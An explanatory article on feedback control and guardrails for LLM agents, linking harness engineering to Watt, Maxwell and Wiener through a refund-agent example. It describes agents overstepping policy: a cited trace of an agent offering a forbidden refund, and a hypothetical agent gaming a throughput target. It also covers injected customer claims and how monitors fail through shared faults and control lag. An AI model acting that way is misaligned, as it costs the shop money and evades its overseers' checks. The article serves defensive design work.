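# Closed-loop control and guardrails for LLM agents, and their roots in cybernetics

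## What a control loop around an LLM agent is

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) working in a loop in which it chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called its harness, builds the text the model receives, carries out the tool calls, checks results and determines when to retry or stop. Engineers keep an agent within bounds by adding monitors, which measure or estimate whether its behaviour is acceptable, and guardrails, which check a proposed action or output and can stop it, change it or send it back. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, and from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. Both fields distinguish closed loops, in which the measured result of an action affects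 the next action, from open loops, in which it does not.

The running example is a customer-service agent for an online shop that can issue refunds under three rules: it must verify the customer's identity first, may refund at most 200 dollars without a supervisor's approval, and may refund each order only once. The shop can write these rules into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. The shop can also make them hard limits, which ordinary code outside the model enforces whatever the model proposes.

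### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt, and the model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

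For the refund agent, the first context holds the shop's policy and the customer's complaint. The model proposes a call to look up the order. The order system returns a price and a delivery date, the harness adds them to the context, and the model proposes its next action, perhaps the refund itself. No money has moved yet, because the model has only generated a request that the harness must carry out. Before the harness does so, code can inspect the request and refuse it.

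The harness also determines what information the model receives at each step. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. The model then makes its next decision without any information the list leaves out.

### Targets, bounds and the parts of a loop

A heated room has all the parts of a control loop. The temperature set on the dial is the target, the room is the controlled system, and the thermometer is the sensor. The error is the target minus the measured temperature. The thermostat is the controller, which turns the error into a command, and the boiler is the actuator, which carries it out. A cold night is a disturbance because it changes the temperature without passing through the controller. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop, since it runs for the same length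 of time however warm the room is.

Choosing the sensor is harder for an agent than for a room. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome it produces. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor that reads only the agent's closing message does not measure that outcome.

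A target is something to approach, so a small error is better than a large one. A bound separates acceptable states from failures, and crossing it even briefly is a failure. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes both ideas from classical cybernetics. For a target, it uses the control law u = K(r − y), where r is the target, y the measured output, u the corrective input and K the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. For a bound, it defines a viability region and requires the system's state to stay inside it at all times. For the refund agent, settling the customer's complaint is a target and the three rules are bounds. A single 260-dollar refund without a supervisor's approval breaks the second rule, even if the agent's refunds average 150 dollars.

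### A worked example

Suppose a system's output y is the sum of an input u, which the controller sets, and a disturbance d, which it does not: y = u + d. The target is 10 and the disturbance is 3. An operator who expects no disturbance sets u to 10 and leaves it there. The output is then 13 and stays 3 too high as long as the disturbance lasts.

A closed loop measures y and moves u by some multiple k of the error:

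u(t+1) = u(t) + k(10 − y(t))

Write e(t) for the error, 10 − y(t). Because d does not change, raising u by any amount lowers the error by the same amount, so

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − k). At k = 0.5 the error halves. At k = 2.5 the multiplier is −1.5, so each step reverses the error's sign and increases its size by half.

| Step | Output, u fixed at 10 | Output, k = 0.5 | Output, k = 1 | Output, k = 2.5 |
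|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 13 | 11.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 10.75 | 10 | 16.75 |
| 3 | 13 | 10.375 | 10 | −0.125 |

The loop converges for any k between 0 and 2. When k is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the target but still ends closer to it. At exactly 2, the result alternates between 13 and 7 forever, and above 2, each correction leaves it further from the target.

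The controller never measures the disturbance. If d rises to 5 after the loop has settled, the output jumps to 12 and the error starts shrinking again by the same rule. Correcting for disturbances without measuring them is the main advantage of feedback, but it depends on an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 2 too low, the loop settles at a true output of 12 while the measured error is zero.

In this law, each new u is the old one plus a correction. By contrast, the law u = K(r − y) computes u afresh from the present error. In the same example, it can come to rest only with an error of 7/(1 + K), because zero error would give zero input. At K = 0.5, the output rests at about 5.3. An agent's context is the closest thing it has to the stored u. A correction keeps acting as long as it stays in the context, but the harness has to repeat it if it is no longer there.

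If the output must never exceed 12, the loop with k = 0.5 breaks that bound at step 0, when the output is 13, even though it later converges. Feedback acts on a measurement, so it can respond to a violation only after it has happened. Keeping the bound requires a limit on u and an assumption about the disturbance. If d never exceeds 3, code that refuses any u above 9 keeps the output at 12 or below at every step. That guarantee fails if d reaches 4. The cap on refunds is easier to enforce because the proposed call includes the amount, so code can compare it with 200 before any money moves.

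The arithmetic applies only loosely to agents, because a refund agent's error is rarely a number and nobody can read off its k. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's feedback arrives as text, such as a compiler error or a search result. They describe a failure they call feedback blindness, in which the model repeats its earlier plan without taking the tool's result into account. This corresponds to k = 0 in the example, because the measurement arrives but does not change the next action. The loop is then effectively open, even if the diagram shows it as closed. The recursion also leaves out the random variation in a model's behaviour from run to run, which adds noise at every step.

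### Which part is the controller?

This vocabulary can be applied to an agent in more than one way. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that uses language models to design controllers or act as them, as well as research that treats the models as systems that need controlling. Two position papers from May 2026 show how much the choice matters.

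*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller. The agent's state is its full context window plus any stored memory. The harness selects which part of that state the model receives, and the model acts as a stochastic policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing one. The environment returns an observation, which the harness filters and validates before writing it into the next state. On this account the model by itself is open-loop, because it receives corrections and memory of earlier steps only through the harness.

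Zhang and colleagues define three quantities for describing error recovery. A run is stable if its expected distance from the set of acceptable goal states never grows from one step to the next. In the worked example, that distance is the size of the error, and the loop with k = 2.5 is not stable. Context drift is the rate at which task-relevant information leaves the context. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and the corrective signal reaching the model. The paper uses these quantities to explain why the same model scores differently under different harnesses, but it offers them as conceptual tools and does not estimate them in its experiment. Control lag also doesn't measure whether the model acts on the correction. A model with feedback blindness could have a lag of one step and still repeat its mistake, so the claim that error recovery belongs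 to the harness rather than the model seems too strong.

Wang and colleagues instead treat the model's policy as the regulator, the context as the system's state and tool results as the feedback signal. This framing raises questions about how well the agent can control its environment: whether it has an action for each situation the environment can produce, whether it revises a plan after a failed call, and whether it loses track of the original task as the context fills with intermediate results. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports tests in which a language model literally acted as the regulator of a physical greenhouse. The model received high-level goals, consulted past data or prediction models, and issued commands to the actuators with short rationales.

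Applied to the refund agent, the two mappings assign the parts as follows.

| Part | Harness as controller | Model as controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The model acting on the shop's order system | The order system and the customer's case |
| Sensor | Code that reads proposed calls and tool results | Tool results in the context |
| Actuator | What the harness puts in the context, and which calls it executes | Tool calls and messages |
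| Disturbance | A misleading customer, a failing tool, an erratic proposal from the model | A misleading customer, a failing tool |

Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, lists recent work that instead controls the choice of the next tool, the routing of subtasks among several agents, or the harness's own code. Paul's own controller picks one of 729 context configurations, which vary in settings such as prompt style, memory policy and number of verification passes, while the model stays fixed. A loop with a controller may still fail to converge. In three of Paul's four 60-episode training runs, the reward drifted slightly downward, which Paul attributes to having far too few episodes for so many options.

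The two main mappings are compatible because one loop sits inside the other. The model regulates the customer's case, and the harness regulates the model. From here on, the controller is the harness and the controlled system is the model acting on its environment, except where a source divides them differently. This division is practical because a refund rule has to hold even when the model gets it wrong, so the model cannot be the part that enforces it.

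### The refund agent with and without guardrails

The three rules resemble rules already used in tests and product documentation. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with simulated customers, requires the agent to authenticate every user by email, or by name and zip code, even when the user has already given a user ID. The retail policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) allows the agent to modify the items in an order only once. A sample test from Anthropic requires a support agent to verify identity and to refund no more than 100 dollars.

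Suppose a customer reports that a pair of headphones costing 260 dollars arrived broken. Without guardrails, the rules exist only as sentences in the prompt. The model proposes an identity check, and the tool confirms the customer's identity. The model then proposes a refund of 260 dollars, and the harness executes it and records the result in the context. The model tells the customer that the refund went through. This loop is closed with respect to the task, because each result shapes the next action, but no component has checked the refund against the 200-dollar limit. Even if the model notices the breach one step later, the refund has already been paid.

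With guardrails, the harness runs three checks on any refund call before executing it. The identity check passes. The amount check fails, so the harness withholds the call and returns corrective feedback that refunds above 200 dollars need a supervisor's approval and this one is for 260. This message is added to the context, and the model can now propose asking a supervisor. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents this kind of pause, in which a sensitive tool call waits until a person approves or rejects it. If the supervisor agrees, the harness issues the refund and records it against the order. If the confirmation is lost and the model proposes the same refund again, the third check blocks it.

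*LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a trace of such a correction from a simulated retail task. A customer wanted to return a tablet worth 989.70 dollars and receive the refund on a Mastercard. The policy allowed a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and the customer had paid with a gift card. The agent offered the Mastercard refund anyway, and the customer accepted. A gate in front of the database then blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model, and the run earned full marks. This single successful run illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works. The gate also acted only on the database, so it didn't prevent the agent from promising the customer a refund that the shop would not make.

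The three checks need different information. The amount is in the call itself. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses a similar cap as its example, and AWS says the gateway that applies such policies intercepts each tool call outside the agent's code. The identity check is harder because it needs a trustworthy record of what happened earlier in the conversation. The once-per-order rule needs a record that outlasts the conversation, since the same customer may come back tomorrow. A policy of the kind AWS describes depends only on the request and the data attached to it, so another component has to store past refunds and supply that information with each request.

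## From steam-engine governors to agent harnesses

Engineers built control loops long before anyone had a theory of them. In 1788 James Watt adapted a centrifugal device, which millers already used on their millstones, to keep a steam engine's speed steady. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The balls are the sensor and the valve is the actuator, so nobody has to adjust the steam by hand. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides.

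### When a governor settles and when it oscillates

In that year the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, published the first theoretical study of these machines. He separated moderators, which only reduce a change in speed, from true governors, which bring the speed back to its normal value. Write v for the engine's speed, V for its normal speed, P for the driving power, R for the resistance, M for the machine's inertia and F for the strength of the correction. A moderator applies a force proportional to the present error:

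M·dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

At a steady speed the left side is zero, so v = V + (P − R)/F. If P exceeds R by 5 and F is 10, the engine runs 0.5 too fast for as long as the surplus lasts. The control law u = K(r − y) leaves the same kind of permanent error. Maxwell classed Watt's governor as a moderator.

A true governor has a separate moving part with inertia B, whose position y adds a braking force G·y to the machine. The speed error pushes that part:

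B·d²y/dt² = F(v − V)

The part can stay at rest only when v equals V, so the machine cannot settle at the wrong speed. The loop that adds each correction to a stored input removes its error in the same way.

A stored correction can also overshoot. When the engine has slowed to its normal speed, the moving part is still displaced and still braking, so the speed falls too low before the part returns. Maxwell listed four things a disturbance can do: grow steadily, shrink steadily, oscillate with growing swings or oscillate with shrinking swings. A good governor allows only the two that shrink. For a governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, whose moving part also met a viscous resistance Y, Maxwell showed that disturbances die out only if

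(F/M + Y/B) · (Y/B) > G/B

With M, B, F and Y all equal to 1, this requires G to be below 2. At exactly 2, the engine's swings stay the same size indefinitely, and above 2 they grow until the part reaches the limits of its travel. Raising Y to 2 moves the limit on G from 2 to 6, so adding damping allows a stronger correction. Maxwell suggested getting the damping from a weight hung in a viscous liquid.

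The adjustments on Jenkin's machine made it possible to watch this happen. Stronger settings corrected the speed more and more quickly, until the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell thought inventors generally missed such motions because they focused on how a machine was designed to act.

Engineers had already built and used a governor that combined two designs when Maxwell analyzed its stability. He found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. Edward Routh found the general stability criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895. Builders of LLM agents are in a weaker position than the builders of that governor because they have no equation of motion for their working systems.

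### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would extrapolate a plane's track to the point where a shell could meet it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a general classification of behaviour.

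In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described behaviour only from outside, by what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly running approaches no final condition. They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct the movement along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to change the movement. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its course continuously and also predicts, running towards where the mouse will be. An LLM agent that writes out ten tool calls in advance and runs them without reading the results acts without feedback, as the snake does.

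They also described the problem Maxwell had studied, though they did not mention him. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The light now gives it a stronger signal from the other side, so it overshoots again by more, and it eventually misses. They compared this with patients whose cerebellum is damaged, and whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, so that the water spills. They even suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

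The 1943 paper gave engineers and physiologists the same terms for describing a torpedo and a hand. It also made purpose observable, because an observer can infer what a system is aiming for from how it corrects its errors. Under this definition, a system's purpose is the condition its corrections approach, which may differ from the one its builder intended. Wiener returned to this problem 17 years later.

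### Cybernetics and Wiener's warning

Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947 from the Greek for steersman. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, he did not know that Plato had used a related word for piloting, or that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used one for the science of government. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication as one subject, in animals as well as machines, because an error can be corrected only if information about it reaches something that can act on it.

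Wiener mentioned the steering engines of ships as an early and well-developed form of feedback in the passage that introduces the name "cybernetics", which MIT Libraries (2011) quote in part. He also credited Maxwell with the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms, in a sentence that appears on a page from the German art exhibition documenta, *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*. This credit doesn't show an unbroken line of influence, since readers had largely overlooked Maxwell's paper before 1948, according to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015). In his review of Wiener's book, *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, von Neumann (1949) wrote that Maxwell's paper guaranteed, "as it were, the intellectual pedigree of the subject". The new field claimed Maxwell as a predecessor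 in retrospect, while engineers had learned the mathematics of stability through Routh and Hurwitz.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener worried about machines that learn. His example was a draughts program that adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position by comparing its wins with its losses. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control of it, despite having chosen every feature it could weigh.

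Wiener's warning has two parts, and the first concerns time. Human supervision is a feedback loop, and a supervisor who learns of a problem too late cannot correct it, even with a good off switch. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

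Wiener also wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If a war-gaming machine's scoring rules differ from what a country wants, the machine could win on points while destroying the country.

Both parts apply to the refund agent. Suppose the shop gives it the target of closing as many complaints per hour as possible. The agent could verify each customer's identity and refund every order up to 200 dollars once, even if nothing was wrong with the goods. It would break none of the three rules, and better feedback would only help it give away money faster. A manager who reads a weekly summary would find out only after several thousand refunds.

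### The split from symbolic AI

In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. Research after the workshop came to centre on symbolic AI, in which a program represents a problem as discrete symbols and searches for a sequence of rule-governed steps that solves it. Proving a theorem this way involves no sensors or outside disturbances, whereas cybernetics had started with bodies and machines that stay on course despite such disturbances.

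McCarthy later said he chose the new name partly because he thought cybernetics' focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and partly to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. But the break with cybernetics was not immediate. In 1956 McCarthy and Claude Shannon edited *Automata Studies*, which included a paper by W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist whose law of requisite variety became a central result of cybernetics.

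Institutions then widened the gap. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards connects the growth of symbolic AI with time-sharing computers and with money from ARPA, the US military's research agency, which supported a few large laboratories. Cybernetics drew on physiology, psychiatry, mathematics and engineering, and few universities had a department for it. It flourished into the 1960s and lost favour in the 1970s. In a conversation reported in *A network of constant interactions and communications*, Pickering suggested the anti-technology feeling of the Vietnam years as one possible reason for the decline, but that can't explain the split, which began about 15 years earlier.

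### Where feedback survived

Feedback itself never went out of use. Control engineers kept the mathematics, and students still learn the Routh-Hurwitz stability criterion. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error from a reward signal, also uses a loop of action and measured result. Wang and colleagues call it in essence a special case of cybernetics. That description fits its structure, but Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, trace the field's history mainly to optimal control and the psychology of animal learning.

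Two precedents from computer operations are closer to agent harnesses. In 2001 IBM began to promote autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. The aim was for large computer systems to manage themselves. In IBM's design, software monitors the system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, and all four stages share a store of knowledge about the system. Applied to the refund agent, this loop could adjust the guardrail that regulates individual refunds. The monitoring stage might count refunds per hour, and the analysis stage might find that they have tripled since yesterday. The planning stage might then choose to lower the approval threshold from 200 dollars to 50, and the execution stage would change the setting.

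Kubernetes, an open-source system many companies use to run software across groups of servers, uses a narrower version of the same idea. An engineer declares a desired state, such as three running copies of a program. A controller repeatedly compares that with the actual state and tries to correct any difference, so if one copy crashes, it starts another. The project's documentation makes the link to control engineering explicit by introducing controllers with the example of a thermostat.

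Kubernetes has an error that is easy to count and a correction with a predictable effect, and an agent harness usually lacks both. If three copies are requested and two are running, the error is one, and starting another copy normally reduces it by one. When a harness asks a model to improve a badly organised program, it has no such count, and the model's next attempt may make the program worse.

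### The revival of 2026

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) brought the word "cybernetics" back into discussions of agents, although the word does not appear in it. The blog post, published on 11 February 2026, described how a team at OpenAI had produced about a million lines of software without writing any by hand. The engineers instead designed the environment in which the Codex agents worked, including the tests, rules and documentation that corrected them.

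On 7 March, in *Harness Engineering Is Cybernetics*, the pseudonymous writer @odysseus0z (2026) placed this post third in a series, after Watt's governor and Kubernetes. In this account, each time someone built a sensor and an actuator good enough to close a loop that a person had been closing by hand, the person's job changed from making corrections to designing the mechanism that makes them. Software already had such loops at lower levels, with compilers checking syntax and test suites checking behaviour. But only people could judge whether a change suited a system's architecture and carry out the repair. @odysseus0z argues that language models can now do both, provided that engineers write down what counts as good in their own system.

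The argument about sensors explains well why such loops appeared in 2026 and not earlier, but it leaves out the risk that a sensor shares the faults of what it measures. A thermometer and a boiler fail for different reasons, so the thermometer still gives a low reading when the boiler fails. When a language model writes code and a copy of it reviews that code, both can miss the same errors, and the loop can settle on code that passes only its own review. @odysseus0z also writes that the worker at the valve went on to design the governor, but offers no evidence that the people who lost the valve jobs got the design jobs.

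In May, Wang and colleagues proposed a research programme called Agent Cybernetics. They derive a principle for designing agents from each of six results in classical cybernetics, and give practical recommendations for agents that write software, operate computers or do research.

| Classical result | Principle for agents | One recommendation or example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Wiener) | Every tool result must affect the next decision | After a failed test, the harness rejects any new edit that comes without a diagnosis |
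| Requisite variety (Ashby) | The agent needs enough distinct actions and internal distinctions for its environment | Give an agent that can only edit text the means to handle build systems and dependencies |
| Homeostasis (Cannon, Ashby) | A fast loop holds the goal steady and a slow loop revises it | Put the original specification back into the context every 20 to 50 steps |
| The black box (Ashby, Wiener) | Treat prior knowledge of the environment as a hypothesis | Run a read-only command before one that changes anything |
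| Second-order cybernetics (von Foerster) | The agent must monitor its own reasoning as well as its results | Detect long runs of identical actions |
| Channel capacity (Shannon, Wiener) | Keep only what helps the next decision | Replace a full error log with a short account of the cause |

A black box, in the fourth row, is a system whose inside an observer cannot inspect, so the observer learns about it by trying inputs and recording outputs. Second-order cybernetics, in the fifth row, was developed by Heinz von Foerster and includes the observer in the system under study. Wang and colleagues use the term for a regulator that acts on another regulator, by changing the agent's strategy when the agent's record shows that the current one has stopped working.

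### Descent or resemblance

The claim that harness engineering is cybernetics can mean that the practice has the same structure as the older field, or that it came from it. There is good evidence for a shared structure, while the evidence for descent is strong at the beginning but stops before 2026. Routh's answer to Maxwell's question won a prize for which Maxwell was an examiner. Wiener worked on the predictor, the 1943 paper and the 1948 book. Wang and colleagues cite and openly build on Wiener, Ashby, Shannon and von Foerster.

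The link between those writers and the engineers who built the harnesses is missing. Lopopolo writes of feedback loops and control systems but names neither Wiener nor any other cyberneticist. He draws his comparisons from software and management, likening the regular clean-up of bad code to garbage collection (the automatic freeing of unused memory) and the setting of central rules to the leadership of a large platform team. A commentary on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, which is also titled *Harness Engineering*, points out that the word "harness" occurs only once in the body of OpenAI's post. It suggests that the post's title was an afterthought prompted by a recent post by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto.

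His use of the word "feedback" does not establish that the idea came from cybernetics either. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted in 1943 that engineers already used the term in two senses, so it could have reached software without passing through cybernetics. @odysseus0z acknowledges that the feeling of having seen the pattern before came while reading OpenAI's post. Wang and colleagues complain that engineers assembled tool loops, memory and harnesses by trial and error. If they are right, the engineers found these arrangements without the theory, which further weakens the case that harnesses descend from cybernetics.

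Wiener's warning also reappears in later discussions. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, expresses surprise at how strongly passages from 1960 overlap with the forum's discussions of AI risk. That surprise suggests independent discovery at least as much as influence. Some indirect influence is still likely, since many engineers study control theory, but none of these texts documents it.

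### New names or new predictions

A sceptic can say that the vocabulary only renames testing and code review. @odysseus0z concedes much of this. The essay says agents need documentation, automated tests, written architectural decisions and fast feedback, all of which engineering books have recommended for the last 30 years. Neglecting these practices now does more damage, because an agent that hasn't been given a convention in writing will break it in every change it makes, around the clock. This argument is about the speed and volume of agents' work and doesn't depend on cybernetics.

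Wang and colleagues answer the charge that they offer nothing new by arguing that cybernetics explains why existing practices work, which supports their case. This is weak support, because a theory general enough to describe a thermostat, a cat and a company can be fitted afterwards to almost any practice that succeeds. Their better reply is that the theory exposes gaps in existing practice. They say that agents in all three of their domains fail to detect when they are repeating themselves: coding agents edit and fail in cycles, computer-using agents click the same dead button, and research agents keep retrieving the same cluster of papers. They predict that simple statistics over the log of recent actions would catch such failures with little overhead and no change to the model.

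That prediction has the merit of being testable. A team could run the same tasks with and without a monitor that interrupts after a set number of identical calls, and compare the success rates. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment, and ordinary software already limits retries without drawing on von Foerster. The theory also doesn't specify where to set the limit. They propose restating the goal every 20 to 50 steps, but they don't derive that interval either. Their rule for what to keep in the context is even harder to apply, because it depends on how much a passage increases the mutual information between the agent's next action and the correct goal, which nobody can measure in a running agent.

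Maxwell's limit on how strong a correction can be before the machine starts to swing is the oldest candidate for a useful prediction, and a better one. A team that thinks in terms of control would look for a similar limit in an agent by varying the number of reviews on the same set of tasks and finding the point at which the agent begins to undo correct work. Thinking only in terms of code review gives a team little reason to expect such a limit, so it may respond to each failure by adding another reviewer.

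## Deciding where the checks go

An engineer can influence an agent before the model proposes anything, by changing what it reads or which tools it has, or afterwards, by checking its output. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks calls the first kind of control guides and the second sensors. An agent needs both, because with sensors alone it keeps making the same mistakes and needs correcting every time, and nobody can tell whether the guides work without sensors.

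Böckeler also divides controls by what carries them out. Computational controls are ordinary programs, such as linters (which scan code for forbidden patterns), type checkers and tests. They run in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Inferential controls rely on a language model's judgement, as when a second model reviews the agent's work. They cost more, take longer and can give different results from one run to the next, but they can assess meaning. The refund agent could use all four combinations.

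| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | The harness leaves the refund tool off the tool list until the identity check succeeds | The prompt states the shop's refund policy |
| Sensor | Code compares the proposed amount with 200 dollars | A second model reads the draft reply for promises the shop will not keep |

### What sensors catch in practice

Computational sensors reliably find structural faults in code, such as overly complex functions or missing test coverage. A reviewing model can sometimes detect when two passages do the same job in different ways. According to Böckeler, neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug or a misunderstood instruction, and no sensor can establish that software is correct if nobody specified what it should do.

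Böckeler tried a range of sensors in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). Agents rebuilt an internal analytics dashboard with almost no written guidance, so that the sensors' effect would be easier to see. One tool enforced which folders could import code from which others. The agents broke its rules a few times and corrected themselves after reading the error messages. The wording of such messages seemed to matter. Böckeler let the agents raise certain limits in exceptional cases, and they did so often only for function complexity, the one limit whose message lacked instructions on how to respond.

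Tests gave false reassurance about one file. They executed every statement in it but missed 13 of the small faults that a mutation-testing tool introduced. Model reviews depended on what the model could read. Given only counts of imports and calls, a model criticised a component for a design that Böckeler had chosen on purpose. A review with better prompts and access to the code recognised the component's purpose and found real problems, including three almost identical files. A second run found a problem that the first had missed. These results come from one developer and one application, so they don't provide error rates.

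Cost and speed determine when each sensor runs. Böckeler ran linters, type checks and tests while the agent worked and again after each change joined the main codebase, but ran model reviews of security and modularity less often. When a sensor keeps catching the same fault, a guide may be the better remedy. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, recommends changing the harness that produced a faulty result rather than correcting the result itself, because people can't inspect code as fast as agents write it.

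### Five places to check a refund

Developers can usually undo a bad edit before anyone uses the software, so checking the edit afterwards is often enough. A refund is harder to reverse, so the refund agent also needs checks before the harness executes a call. Its loop has five natural places for checks.

| Point | What a check can see | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | The customer's claims, including text that poses as an instruction | Tell whether the model will act on them |
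| Plan | The intended order of steps, such as a refund before an identity check | Hold the model to the plan |
| Tool call | The exact action and amount | Judge from these alone whether the customer deserves the refund |
| Tool result | Whether the call worked, and any suspicious text it returned | Stop the call that produced the result |
| Finished task | The order database beside the agent's closing message | Prevent actions the harness has already executed |

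Suppose the customer with the broken $260 headphones writes that a supervisor has already approved a full refund. A check on incoming text can mark this as an unconfirmed claim. If the model's plan goes straight from the identity check to the refund, a reviewer can point out the missing approval before the agent wastes a step. If the reviewer misses it, the amount check still blocks the call, because it uses the shop's records to confirm approval, not the customer's message.

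Now suppose a supervisor approves the refund, but the payment service times out after paying it. The check on the tool result should look up the order before the agent tries again. A final check can compare the agent's draft reply with the database and hold the reply back if it says the refund failed.

The tool call is the best place for a hard limit, because the proposed action is exact and hasn't run yet. Many harnesses provide hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed moments, such as before and after every tool call. Liu explains in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) that an institution can use hooks to add its own policy without changing the harness's core code. The incoming text and the plan often need a model to interpret them, so checks there are better at preventing wasted work than at guaranteeing a limit.

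### Control lag

The result of a check also has to reach the model in time. Zhang and colleagues use "control lag" to mean the number of steps from detection to correction. During those steps, the model keeps acting on a faulty record.

Suppose at step 4 the refund agent's identity tool matches the customer to someone else with the same name. A check detects that the email addresses differ, but it runs in the background, and its warning reaches the model only at the end of step 7, a lag of three steps. At step 5 the agent issues a 180-dollar refund as a gift card. At step 6 it issues another for 150 dollars on a different order. At step 7 it emails a confirmation that includes the real account holder's home address. The three hard limits don't block any of these actions, because both refunds are under 200 dollars, each order has had only one, and the record shows a verified identity. The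 shop may be able to cancel the gift cards but can't recall the email.

If the harness holds every call until the check finishes, the lag falls to zero steps and the customer waits a little longer. As a compromise, the harness can hold only the calls that change something or send information out, and let the agent keep reading records while a check is pending.

Control lag excludes the time it takes to detect a fault. A weekly audit that alerts the model as soon as it finds a fault has a control lag of zero, even if the fault is six days old. An engineer comparing places for a check should therefore add the detection time to the control lag.

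Lag also limits how strongly a controller can safely correct. In the earlier numerical example, the loop with k = 0.5 halved its error at every step. Suppose each measurement now arrives three steps late:

u(t+1) = u(t) + k(10 − y(t−3))

The output stays at 13 until the first measurement arrives. It then falls past the target of 10 to 6.25, because the controller is still responding to an error it has already removed. It swings up to 14.5, then down to about 4.7, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the loop converges only if k is below about 0.445, whereas without delay the limit was 2. An agent can make the same kind of mistake if it receives a late instruction to fix something it has already fixed.

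### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

An OpenAI codebase of about a million lines combines guides and sensors. Lopopolo reports that three engineers, later seven, started with an empty repository in August 2025 and merged about 1,500 agent-written changes in five months. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, but it crowded the task out of the context and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points the agent to more detailed documents. Ordinary programs check that those documents are current and correctly linked.

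The main constraint is architectural. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Custom linters and structural tests reject violations. Other linters enforce naming rules, file-size limits and a standard format for logs. The team put repair instructions in the error messages, so a failed check also shows the agent how to fix the code.

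For each change, an agent can start a separate copy of the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs, so it can reproduce a bug and test its own fix. It then reviews the change, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they all approve. People may review changes but don't have to.

These checks didn't stop the code from gradually getting worse, because agents copied whatever patterns they found in it, including bad ones. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down their principles and scheduled background agents to find code that departed from them, grade each part of the codebase and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in less than a minute.

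The team let few checks block a merge because, in its setting, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. It would be wrong for the refund agent at any volume, because detecting a bad payment later doesn't bring the money back.

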